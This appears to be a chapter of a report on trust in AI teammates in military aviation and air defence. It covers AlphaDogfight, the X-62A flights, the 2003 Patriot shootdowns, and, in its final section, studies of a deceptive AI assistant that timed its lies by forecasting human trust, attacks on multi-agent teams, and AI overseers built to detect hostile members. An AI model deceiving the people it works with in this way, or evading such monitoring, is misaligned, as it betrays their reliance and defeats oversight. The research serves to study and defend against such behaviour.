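Lockheed Martin's developers published more detail about their agent, which also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe training three separate flying policies. One is for getting behind the enemy and staying there, and the other two are for finding shots from any direction, one aggressively and one more cautiously. Each can move the simulated stick, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. A fourth learned policy, the selector, chooses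 among the three 10 times a second.

The agent learned the flying and the switching, but people designed much of what it learned from. In the contest, an aircraft did damage only while the enemy was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a rate of

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500, for a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet

An untrained agent would almost never get into that position by chance, so it would have nothing to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added rewards for helpful steps along the way. In simplified form, the selector's reward is

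reward = (gun aimed at the enemy) − (enemy's gun aimed at you) − (flying too low) − θ/180

where θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the enemy. The last term gives the agent a reason to turn towards the enemy long before it can shoot. Fighter pilots also advised on the rewards for the policy that gets behind the enemy. The agents first trained against easy scripted opponents, then against a changing set of about 30 that included their own earlier versions.

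The contest favoured software in several ways. The simulator gave each agent the enemy's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health. Fights ended when an aircraft ran out of health or dropped below the minimum altitude, or when time ran out, so a near-collision carried no penalty in itself. Heron's agent won with accurate head-on gun attacks as the aircraft first passed each other, while Banger used tactics closer to standard F-16 training. Banger lost the fifth fight too, but he survived the early passes by manoeuvring out of the plane of the fight, which suggests that he was adapting. DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, qualified the result in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), saying the AI had beaten a pilot "in this limited environment".

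Lockheed Martin's agent was also unexpectedly brittle when the hardware changed. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different kinds of graphics processor. The differences were around one part in a million, but at 50 decisions a second they built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The developers suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, but hadn't confirmed it. They fixed the problem by rounding the inputs and outputs during training. A team that checked its policy on one computer and flew it on another could have the same problem.

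AlphaDogfight shows how well a learned policy can fight as an opponent, but gives very little evidence about how it would do as a teammate. An agent in a one-on-one fight has no teammate to protect, wait for or avoid hitting. Surprising the other pilot also helps the agent win, whereas people playing Hanabi preferred partners they could predict.

In February 2021, DARPA's follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), gave AI agents a teammate in simulated fights of two AI-flown aircraft against one. In *DARPA Tests AI Dogfighting in Two-Versus-One Simulations* (2021), published by the aerospace engineers' society AIAA, Javorsek explains that these fights let researchers see how the agents handled restrictions on firing. An agent now had to hold its fire if its partner was in the way. As in the Army's pursuit experiments, though, a win wouldn't prove that the pair had coordinated.

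### The X-62A: AI in a real cockpit

In December 2022, ACE put its software aboard the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported 12 flights in 16 days, using agents from ACE and from one of its own programmes. In 2023, the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first in-air tests of their kind. They included "nose-to-nose" engagements, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

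Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This is good evidence that the AI could manoeuvre close to another jet without alarming experienced pilots. The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* pointed out that the Air Force didn't say who won, so we can't compare the AI's skill with the pilots'.

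It's also unclear how much of the flying was learned. AFRL presents the flights as a breakthrough in machine learning, but DARPA's announcement refers only to "AI algorithms" and doesn't distinguish learned policies from conventional software. An aircraft could combine the two, for example by letting a learned policy choose manoeuvres while scripted limits keep the jet above a safe altitude.

The AI flew against a human pilot in another F-16, and its teammates were the safety pilots who supervised it. Over 21 flights, the developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Frequent changes are normal in a test programme, and many may not have affected how the jet flew. But a pilot who has learned how one version behaves can't assume that the next will behave the same way.

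### What it means to trust an AI by the right amount

DARPA wants the AI to handle the dogfight while the pilot on board manages the wider battle. The pilot could be killed if he never checks on the AI, but watching it the whole time would save him no effort. DARPA's ACE program therefore set out to measure pilots' trust in the AI and calibrate it to what the AI can do.

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) uses a definition from earlier research that compares three probabilities. P_auto is the chance that the AI will succeed at a task, P_man is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand, and P_trust is the pilot's estimate of P_auto.

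- Trust is too high if P_trust > P_man > P_auto.
- Trust is too low if P_trust < P_man < P_auto.

Suppose an enemy has got behind a jet, and the pilot would escape 60% of the time if he flew the jet himself. If he thinks the AI would escape 80% of the time but the true rate is 40%, he relies on it too much, because he leaves it in control when he should take over. If he thinks the AI would escape 40% of the time but the true rate is 80%, he relies on it too little, because he takes over when he should leave it in control. If he guesses 70% and the true rate is 90%, he underestimates the AI but still makes the right choice, so his reliance is neither too high nor too low.

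Relying too much on a teammate can be fatal, as the Patriot losses of 2003 in the next section show. The harm from too little reliance is usually less severe. For example, the seven micromanagers in Bowers and colleagues' study diverted attention from their own aircraft.

P_auto is the hardest number to obtain. Taylor's company, SoarTech, which worked on trust for ACE, planned to estimate it from the AI's past performance in similar situations. This seems reasonable for familiar fights, but the estimate would be least reliable in unfamiliar ones, where the AI has no relevant record. Pilots most need the estimate in those fights because a learned policy is most likely to fail there.

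Taylor tested possible cockpit displays with pilots in virtual reality. The pilots liked a simple indicator of whether the AI classed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, although some wanted to see it only when the jet was on the defensive. The AI's chance of winning was another candidate for display, but it proved hard to compute. The AI also reassessed the fight several times a second, so the display had to slow the changes down so that people could follow them.

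### Measuring trust in flight

Pilots can't fill in a questionnaire about their trust in an AI during a dogfight, so ACE researchers looked for signs of trust they could record in flight. In 2021, test pilots at the University of Iowa began flying an L-29 jet trainer fitted with sensors that recorded their physical responses, according to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*. *Automating Flight Control* explains that the AI generated control inputs for this jet and a safety pilot carried them out.

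Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, report an experiment in which nine pilots flew nine short combat scenarios in the air. Each pilot worked on a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that was fighting an adversary. The researchers tracked three possible signs of trust:

- whether the pilot switched the agent off
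- how much the pilot checked on what it was doing
- how hard the pilot was working mentally

The researchers validated their measurements against conventional ratings of trust and concluded that trust can be measured in real time during a dogfight. They left for later work the question of whether a given level of trust was appropriate, too high or too low. Until that is answered, the measurements can't show whether a pilot's trust is well calibrated. A pilot who rarely looks at the AI may have good reason to rely on it or may be complacent, and his eye movements would look the same in either case.

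In a more recent experiment, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), pilots did combat-related tasks during real aerial manoeuvres, with and without a system meant to help them divide their attention. With the system, they performed better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. This is encouraging, particularly because the flights were real, but the autonomous agents' control of the aircraft was only simulated, so the experiment provides little evidence about how reliable a learned policy is. More trust is also an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the AI too little before; as Taylor points out, good calibration must sometimes lower people's trust in the system.

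These experiments were small and used specialised equipment, but they were unusual because they took place in the air. According to *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems found that most were done in laboratories.

### From one aircraft to several

The Air Force wants much of this work for its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that would fly as wingmen to crewed fighters. In 2024, it expected to field more than a thousand over the next decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. A pilot can't take over from the AI by hand in another aircraft as he could in his own, so he has to decide which jobs to give the wingman, how closely to watch it and when to call it back.

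The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* describes a flight experiment in which a human controller in another jet ordered two AI-enabled L-29s, standing in for drones, to engage simulated enemy fighters. The experiment is evidence that a person in the air can direct two such aircraft. It doesn't show whether the two coordinated with each other, and "AI-enabled" could mean learned policies, scripted rules or both.

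DARPA's current programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is meant to move from one aircraft to several. In July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI agent was flying an ordinary F-16, fitted with a new autonomy kit, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (DARPA, 2026). A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. The main advance over the X-62A is that the Air Force can convert standard jets without changing their core software, and it has converted a group of them.

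Flight tests of several AI agents were still to come. AIR is aimed at fights beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors to find an enemy they can't see. In these fights, an AI won't have the perfect information that the AlphaDogfight agents had. Each aircraft may know something the others don't, so sharing information and dividing up targets will matter more than they did in a duel. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who then ran the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in such conditions and whether it could be trusted.

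DARPA names collaborative combat aircraft only as a future user of what AIR develops, so its announcement doesn't show whether learned policies control the aircraft's teamwork today. The X-62A flights don't show this either, because they involved one AI-flown aircraft at a time. A wingman might use learned policies to manoeuvre while scripted rules keep it in formation and assign its targets, or it might have no learned parts.

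How the aircraft divide targets matters for predicting how such a team would fail. If they follow rules, engineers can look for situations that the rules don't cover. The danger is different if the aircraft learned to divide targets between them, because they may have developed a private convention like those in Hanabi. We can't tell which applies from the flights described here. The Air Force or its contractors would need to say which software makes these decisions and how they trained it.

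## The Patriot friendly-fire losses of 2003

The computer in Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system, classified radar tracks by criteria that engineers had programmed, and it didn't learn from experience. The system is relevant here because soldiers had to supervise its fast decisions in a real war. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within two weeks, killing three aircrew. Official inquiries examined both losses.

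A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station for its operators. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier US system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered airspace, so it has more chances to misidentify something. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode. Crews began to use it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles left operators too little time to control each step of an engagement.

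### A Tornado classified as a missile

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot missile hit it at almost 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the two men who died as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator.

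The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was heading straight for them. The battery sent the track an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

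The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though loading them would have made no difference if the fault had disabled every mode.

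The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. The Tornado followed the published procedures for returning to base, but those procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

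Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. A Tornado starting its descent fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

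US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation, attributing the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British explanation is more convincing, because the IFF failure doesn't explain why the computer classified the aircraft as a missile.

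### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the jet fired an anti-radiation missile at it. The missile damaged the radar but caused no US casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, attributes the attack to a belief that the battery was an enemy missile system.

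Aircrew on Patriot's own side had come to fear it. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes a report by the analyst Benjamin Lambeth that aircrew had to manoeuvre hard and make frantic radio calls to get Patriot radars to break their lock. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home.

White died on 2 April, when a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala as he was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Hawley explains that Patriot units had been keeping their launchers on standby since the Tornado loss. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a second check before each shot.

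The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's account of the shootdown. A battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made the operators at all three sites more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

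Hawley describes that order differently. He writes that electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and found the F/A-18 instead. According to Hawley, the director either didn't know that the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure.

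Hawley's version explains more than Central Command's summary, which omits how operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile. A false track would account for that mistake. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reports that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures. Those violations would be consistent with confusion over the launchers' status, but the published summary included no details.

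The two accounts also differ on blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements could be true if commanders rejected the recommendation. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Why a person in the chain was a weak check

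People took part in both shootdowns. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado chose to fire, and an officer's order released the missile that hit the F/A-18, whether or not he intended a launch. To catch the computer's mistakes, they needed information the computer hadn't already used, enough time to consider it, and some reason to doubt what they saw.

The crew who fired at the Tornado had little information beyond a symbol that the computer had already labelled. The IFF query may have seemed like an independent check, but the system also used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for identifying a hostile missile. The same dead transponder therefore affected both the label and the check.

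In the F/A-18 case, the operators treated agreement among three sites as confirmation. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the sites' errors have a common cause. Suppose each site mistakes a jet for a missile once in 1,000 cases. If the errors are independent, all three will make that mistake together only once in a billion cases. If the same interference always misleads all three at once, they will all be wrong once in 1,000 cases, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than one site's report. The real sites probably fell between these extremes.

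The crews also had little time to act, and long periods of monitoring made it harder to use that time well. After the war, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says people are very poor at staying alert through long periods when nothing unusual happens. Someone who has only been monitoring a system also takes longer to notice a problem and step in. The Patriot crew who fired at the Tornado therefore had to work out what was going on and decide whether to shoot, all within one minute.

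The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot, according to the Ministry of Defence. Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. Hawley adds that the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience level after success in the 1991 war made it complacent. An Army board of inquiry later criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking.

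Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to favour a system's output over other evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as something that both individuals and organisations can do, even when they have contradictory information. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had hardly any contradictory information, so their mistake fits this definition only loosely. The Army's conduct fits it better, because the Army had reports of near misses from 1991 and of similar errors in later tests, yet still told crews to trust the system. The crew's trust was too high to count as calibrated trust, and the Army had taught it to them.

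The number of friendly aircraft made this trust especially dangerous. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Hawley counts 11 engagements in total, two of them against friendly aircraft. Those two mistakes were 18% of the engagements, though only one per 20,500 sorties, a rate that would look excellent in a test. An operator could therefore be right to think that Patriot almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, and still be wrong to feel sure when it reports a missile.

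These figures are rough because many sorties may never have come near a Patriot, while others passed several batteries. The comparison is worse for anti-radiation missiles. All nine engagements of real threats were against ballistic missiles, so if Hawley's count is complete, the only target that a Patriot unit fired at as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

### How much of the blame belongs to automation

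Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board reports that its units engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. The board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Even Hawley accepts that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who had to approve every step.

Stricter human control has its own risks. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. The crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have spared it by waiting longer, but the same delay could have killed them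 if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

The Board also found serious failures outside Patriot's software. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Navy ships couldn't reliably share and match their tracks. A battery could therefore be "very much alone", as the one that shot down the Tornado was. Better identification and communications might have prevented the Tornado loss without any change to the automation.

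But the Board also criticised the automation. It described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator oversight and control, repairs to Mode 4, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the Army Research Laboratory's assessment also called for more effective operator control and a reassessment of how much expertise the job required.

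More control would help only if the operators could use it well. Hawley considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and says that with a poorly trained crew the system is fully automated in practice. He wants crews to work through difficult cases to learn when they can trust the system and when they can't, and developers to test prototypes with expert operators while they can still change the design. He credits the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong and with teaching crews to question its classifications. But in 2017 he reported that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

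A more recent loss also counts against blaming automation alone. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed established patterns of miscommunication and oversights. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that they found no mechanical failure had contributed and called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The ship had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its watch team didn't understand the plan for that night's air strike.

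Automation was partly to blame for the 2003 losses, mainly because the Army operated Patriot in crowded airspace using a mode designed for missile attacks, and did not prepare its crews for the mistakes that would follow. Without automation, the same crews would have had less protection from ballistic missiles and no better way to identify an aircraft that did not respond to identification signals.

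### What changes when the machine has learned

Human supervision has the same limits whether engineers wrote the machine's rules or trained it. A soldier with a minute to approve a learned robot's choice of target also needs independent information and practice at spotting mistakes. If three robots run copies of the same policy on similar sensor data, the soldier shouldn't count their agreement as three independent checks, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

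Training could recreate the mismatch between missile attacks and crowded airspace. A simulator that presents a threat every few minutes gives a learned agent plenty of useful practice, but it may teach the agent to expect threats far more often than they really occur. The agent could score well in the simulator but be too ready to identify a friendly aircraft or soldier as hostile in the field.

Safeguards added later need testing with the whole team. The standby rule was sensible, but combined with automatic mode, it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. With a learned team, a new safeguard may also create conditions that the agents never met in training. Operators would then have to anticipate how the agents respond as well as how the safeguard works.

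Investigators could at least trace Patriot's failures to written rules. The RAF inquiry could compare the Tornado's flight profile with the computer's criteria, explain why the aircraft met them, and find that they were too broad. Engineers could then tighten the criteria. A learned policy may have no written rule that explains a given action. Investigators could replay the recorded observations and change them one at a time, much as the Army's pursuit researchers did with false teammate positions. This might show that the agent would have held fire if the aircraft had been flying more slowly, but it would not necessarily show how the agent would respond to another aircraft at another height.

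Fixing the policy would be harder for the same reason. Developers could retrain it on the case that went wrong, but retraining might also change its behaviour in cases it had handled well. They would have to test those cases again before approving the policy, and crews would have to relearn what to expect from it.

Hawley argues that to intervene well, operators must understand how a system's algorithms determine its actions. Written rules don't guarantee that understanding. The tactical director apparently missed the consequences of a simple rule, and participants in the reconnaissance experiment struggled to apply the agent's rules even after reading them. But the Army could teach future directors what "ready" means in automatic mode. If a learned agent fires on a friendly aircraft, investigators may be able to reconstruct everything it observed and did and still not find a rule to teach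 the next crew.

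## A deceptive or compromised member in a mixed team

The Patriot computer misled its crews by accident, but an enemy who gained control of a machine teammate could mislead soldiers deliberately, and could save false reports for the moments when they would do the most harm. The evidence on this danger comes from laboratory games and simulations with learned policies and language models, not from field trials or real operations.

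### An assistant that turned after ten rounds

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, put a hostile assistant into teams of people, with funding from the Army Research Office. Seventy-five university students formed 25 teams of three, and each team played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. A round goes like this:

1. The players choose an easy, medium or hard question.
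2. Each player answers alone and states a level of confidence.
3. The players see the assistant's answer and discuss the question. Each of them then divides a fixed number of points among the three players and the assistant.
4. The game reveals the correct answer, and the team scores every point that went to a member who was right.

The score is Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the share of points player i gives to member j, and pⱼ is 1 if member j was right and 0 otherwise. Players therefore do best by correctly judging whom to believe.

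For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and had a fixed accuracy of 75%. In the other 15, it chose between right and wrong answers to harm the team, and nobody told the players about the change. The assistant knew the correct answer and which players had found it, in the current round and in earlier ones. It used only this record, not the chat, to decide when to lie. When it lied, it sided with the team's most accurate player if that player was wrong, so the lie looked like an honest mistake.

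The assistant timed its lies by forecasting how the players' trust would change. In 12 teams it used a formula from psychology, and in the other 13 it used a small neural network trained on earlier games. Planning ahead with a model of the environment, in this case the players' trust, is called model-based reinforcement learning.

### The Beta model of trust

The formula extends one that Guo and Yang published in 2021 for a single person and a single machine. A person's trust in a teammate is a number t between 0 and 1, drawn at random from a Beta distribution, a probability curve whose shape depends on two parameters:

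t ~ Beta(1 + w_s n_s, 1 + w_f n_f)

Here n_s and n_f count the teammate's successes and failures so far, and w_s and w_f set how strongly the person reacts to each. The weights can differ for human and machine teammates. With no record, every level of trust is equally likely. Successes shift the curve toward higher trust, failures shift it toward lower trust, and a longer record makes it narrower. Average trust is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two.

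In an invented example, a player weights each failure three times as heavily as each success (w_f = 1.5, w_s = 0.5), and the assistant has been right eight times and wrong twice.

- Before the lie, the parameters are 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 and 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, so average trust is 5/9, or 0.56.
- After one lie, the second parameter rises to 5.5, and average trust falls to 5/10.5, or 0.48.
- Four correct answers in a row would raise the first parameter to 7 and bring average trust back to 0.56.

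The model then scales each player's trust in all four members so that it adds up to 1. If the player's unscaled trust in the three humans (including himself) stays at 1.5 in total, the lie reduces the assistant's share of his points from about 27% to 24%, a small loss for misleading the team on a question.

The same lie in the first round would have cut average trust from 0.50 to 0.29. In this model, a lie lowers trust less when it follows a record of good answers, and the assistant had built one over ten honest rounds.

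But when Musaffar and colleagues tested the formula on teams left out of the fitting, it predicted the students' division of points less accurately than assuming equal shares did. The neural network did best. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Learning to Lie* is more favourable to this psychological model, describing it as not far behind the network.

### How much harm the assistant did

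Both versions of the assistant lowered the average score compared with the honest rounds. The drop was statistically significant with the neural network (p < 0.01) but not with the formula (p = 0.12), and the network did significantly more harm than the formula (p < 0.05). The 2025 paper shows the size of the drop only in charts. Papernotes' *Learning to Lie*, an online summary of the conference version, gives second-hand figures of 24% for the network and 15% for the formula.

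No team kept an honest assistant for all 25 rounds, so the comparison is between earlier and later rounds. Harder questions probably don't explain the fall. In a breakdown of 375 rounds, the mix of difficulty hardly changed, and average accuracy rose from about 42% to 45%.

It is less clear how much of the harm came from deception. An assistant with 75% accuracy was better than most players, so a team would also lose points if the assistant broke down and began to guess. The experiment did not test this. The difference between the two versions suggests that a better forecast of trust makes lies more harmful, but the versions also had different rewards and planned over different numbers of rounds.

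With the neural network, the points the students gave to the assistant's answers fell steadily over the 15 rounds. The students didn't learn to rely more on their best player, though, and Musaffar and colleagues conclude that their distrust came only after significant harm. Soldiers may not find out for hours whether a report was true, which would give a liar more time. But the attacker would also lose the immediate feedback that this assistant depended on, and the researchers expect their attack to be largely ineffective in real-world conditions for similar reasons.

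They also tested four language models: GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Instead of playing in a live team, each model replayed the students' games, with the recorded answers, results and chat, and divided the points itself. All four scored significantly lower once the assistant turned against the team, although they had been warned that a teammate might be malicious and told to give such a teammate no points. Scores fell most for the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, partly because they had done best in the honest rounds. All four models have long since been superseded, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

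### One captured unit in StarCraft

Teams made up only of learned agents had already shown the same weakness. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked one member of a five-unit team trained with QMIX, on a StarCraft map where each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots. They altered one Stalker's observations so that it would choose harmful actions. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4.

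In a separate test, they controlled the Stalker's actions directly:

| How the Stalker acted | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Taking the action it rated worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Following a policy trained to harm the team | 9.39 | 0% |

Random actions caused nearly all the damage. When the sides are equal, losing one useful unit in five may be enough to lose the battle. Lin and colleagues didn't test a team of four, so we can't tell how much worse a traitor is than a missing unit. Later attacks on the same kind of team had similar results. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also targeted a single Stalker in a QMIX team on this map, and significantly reduced the team's reward and win rate.

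### How one member's error spreads

If a plan needs every member, one failure ruins it. If five robots each do their part correctly 95% of the time, a plan that needs all five works 77% of the time. It never works if one of them always does the wrong thing.

A traitor can also change what its teammates do. Learned agents adapt to their training partners' habits, so they may learn to treat a partner's retreat as a sign of danger. They may still respond that way when an enemy causes the retreat. Lin and colleagues saw the captured Stalker hide until its team was almost beaten, and sometimes lure some of its teammates. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar traitor that first fled and then influenced the normal agents. The Army's scripted Chasers ignored their teammates, so a traitor could not have influenced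 them this way.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. Teams that cooperated better also withstood mild disturbances better, which is a reason not to minimize coordination, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Protection against one kind of disturbance often didn't carry over to another. For example, a policy that coped with slightly wrong actions by every agent could fail when a single agent received bad observations. A team that has passed a test with noisy sensors may therefore still fail when one member is captured.

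### When redundancy and caution help

Redundancy limits the damage when honest members outnumber hostile ones and make their mistakes independently. Suppose each honest robot identifies a vehicle correctly 90% of the time, and a hostile one always reports the wrong answer:

| Robots voting | All honest | One hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 97% | 81% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% |

These invented figures assume the enemy can reach only one robot. They would be too optimistic if the robots ran copies of the same policy, because all of them could make the same mistake, as the three Patriot sites did in 2003.

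Limiting reliance on a machine teammate lowers the team's score when the machine is honest. Suppose, roughly as in the trivia game, that players are right 45% of the time and an honest assistant 75%. A team that gives the assistant 40% of its points will average 57 out of 100, while a team that caps the assistant's share at 20% will average 51 at most. If the assistant turns hostile and is always wrong, the first team will average 27 and the second at least 36. With the full 20% allotted, the cap loses 6 points in an honest round and preserves 9 in a hostile one, so it helps on average only if the assistant is hostile more than 40% of the time, and few real teammates would be. A cap makes more sense where one error does far more harm than a correct answer does good, such as when a machine's report could lead soldiers to fire on their own side.

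An enemy can also exploit caution. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* describes attacks meant to make people stop relying on a useful AI. Caution may not last either. In experiments in *When AI Persuades* (2026), people's trust fell as they repeatedly caught an AI misleading them, but a run of good answers restored it. A mathematical model in *Position* (2025) shows how this recovery can leave people exposed to a second attack.

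### Defences and what they cost

*Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested whether a second AI could identify a hostile assistant from the records of the trivia games. Given ten rounds, the best two language models were right about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given a single round, every model without fine-tuning judged every assistant honest. A model fine-tuned on 50 examples caught all the hostile rounds but raised a false alarm in 17.8% of the honest ones. If false alarms are independent, an honest assistant would have an 86% chance of triggering at least one in ten rounds. Waiting for several alarms reduces this problem, and accuracy peaked at about 78% with a threshold of three, but a hostile assistant keeps its influence in the meantime.

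These results may overstate the overseer's ability. It saw how the players divided their points, so it could have responded to their growing distrust rather than to the assistant's behaviour. The honest rounds also always came first. The paper is inconsistent about whether the overseer saw the correct answers, and nobody has tested the overseer in live teams or against an assistant trying to evade it.

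*DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Army Research Laboratory staff, simulates a surveillance mission with ground robots, an AI agent and a human analyst. The command centre mixes in bait tasks with known answers, such as finding an object planted for a robot. A member that does badly loses trust. If its trust falls below a set level, the command centre reinstalls the robot's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst. Neighbouring robots also check a sighting from other angles.

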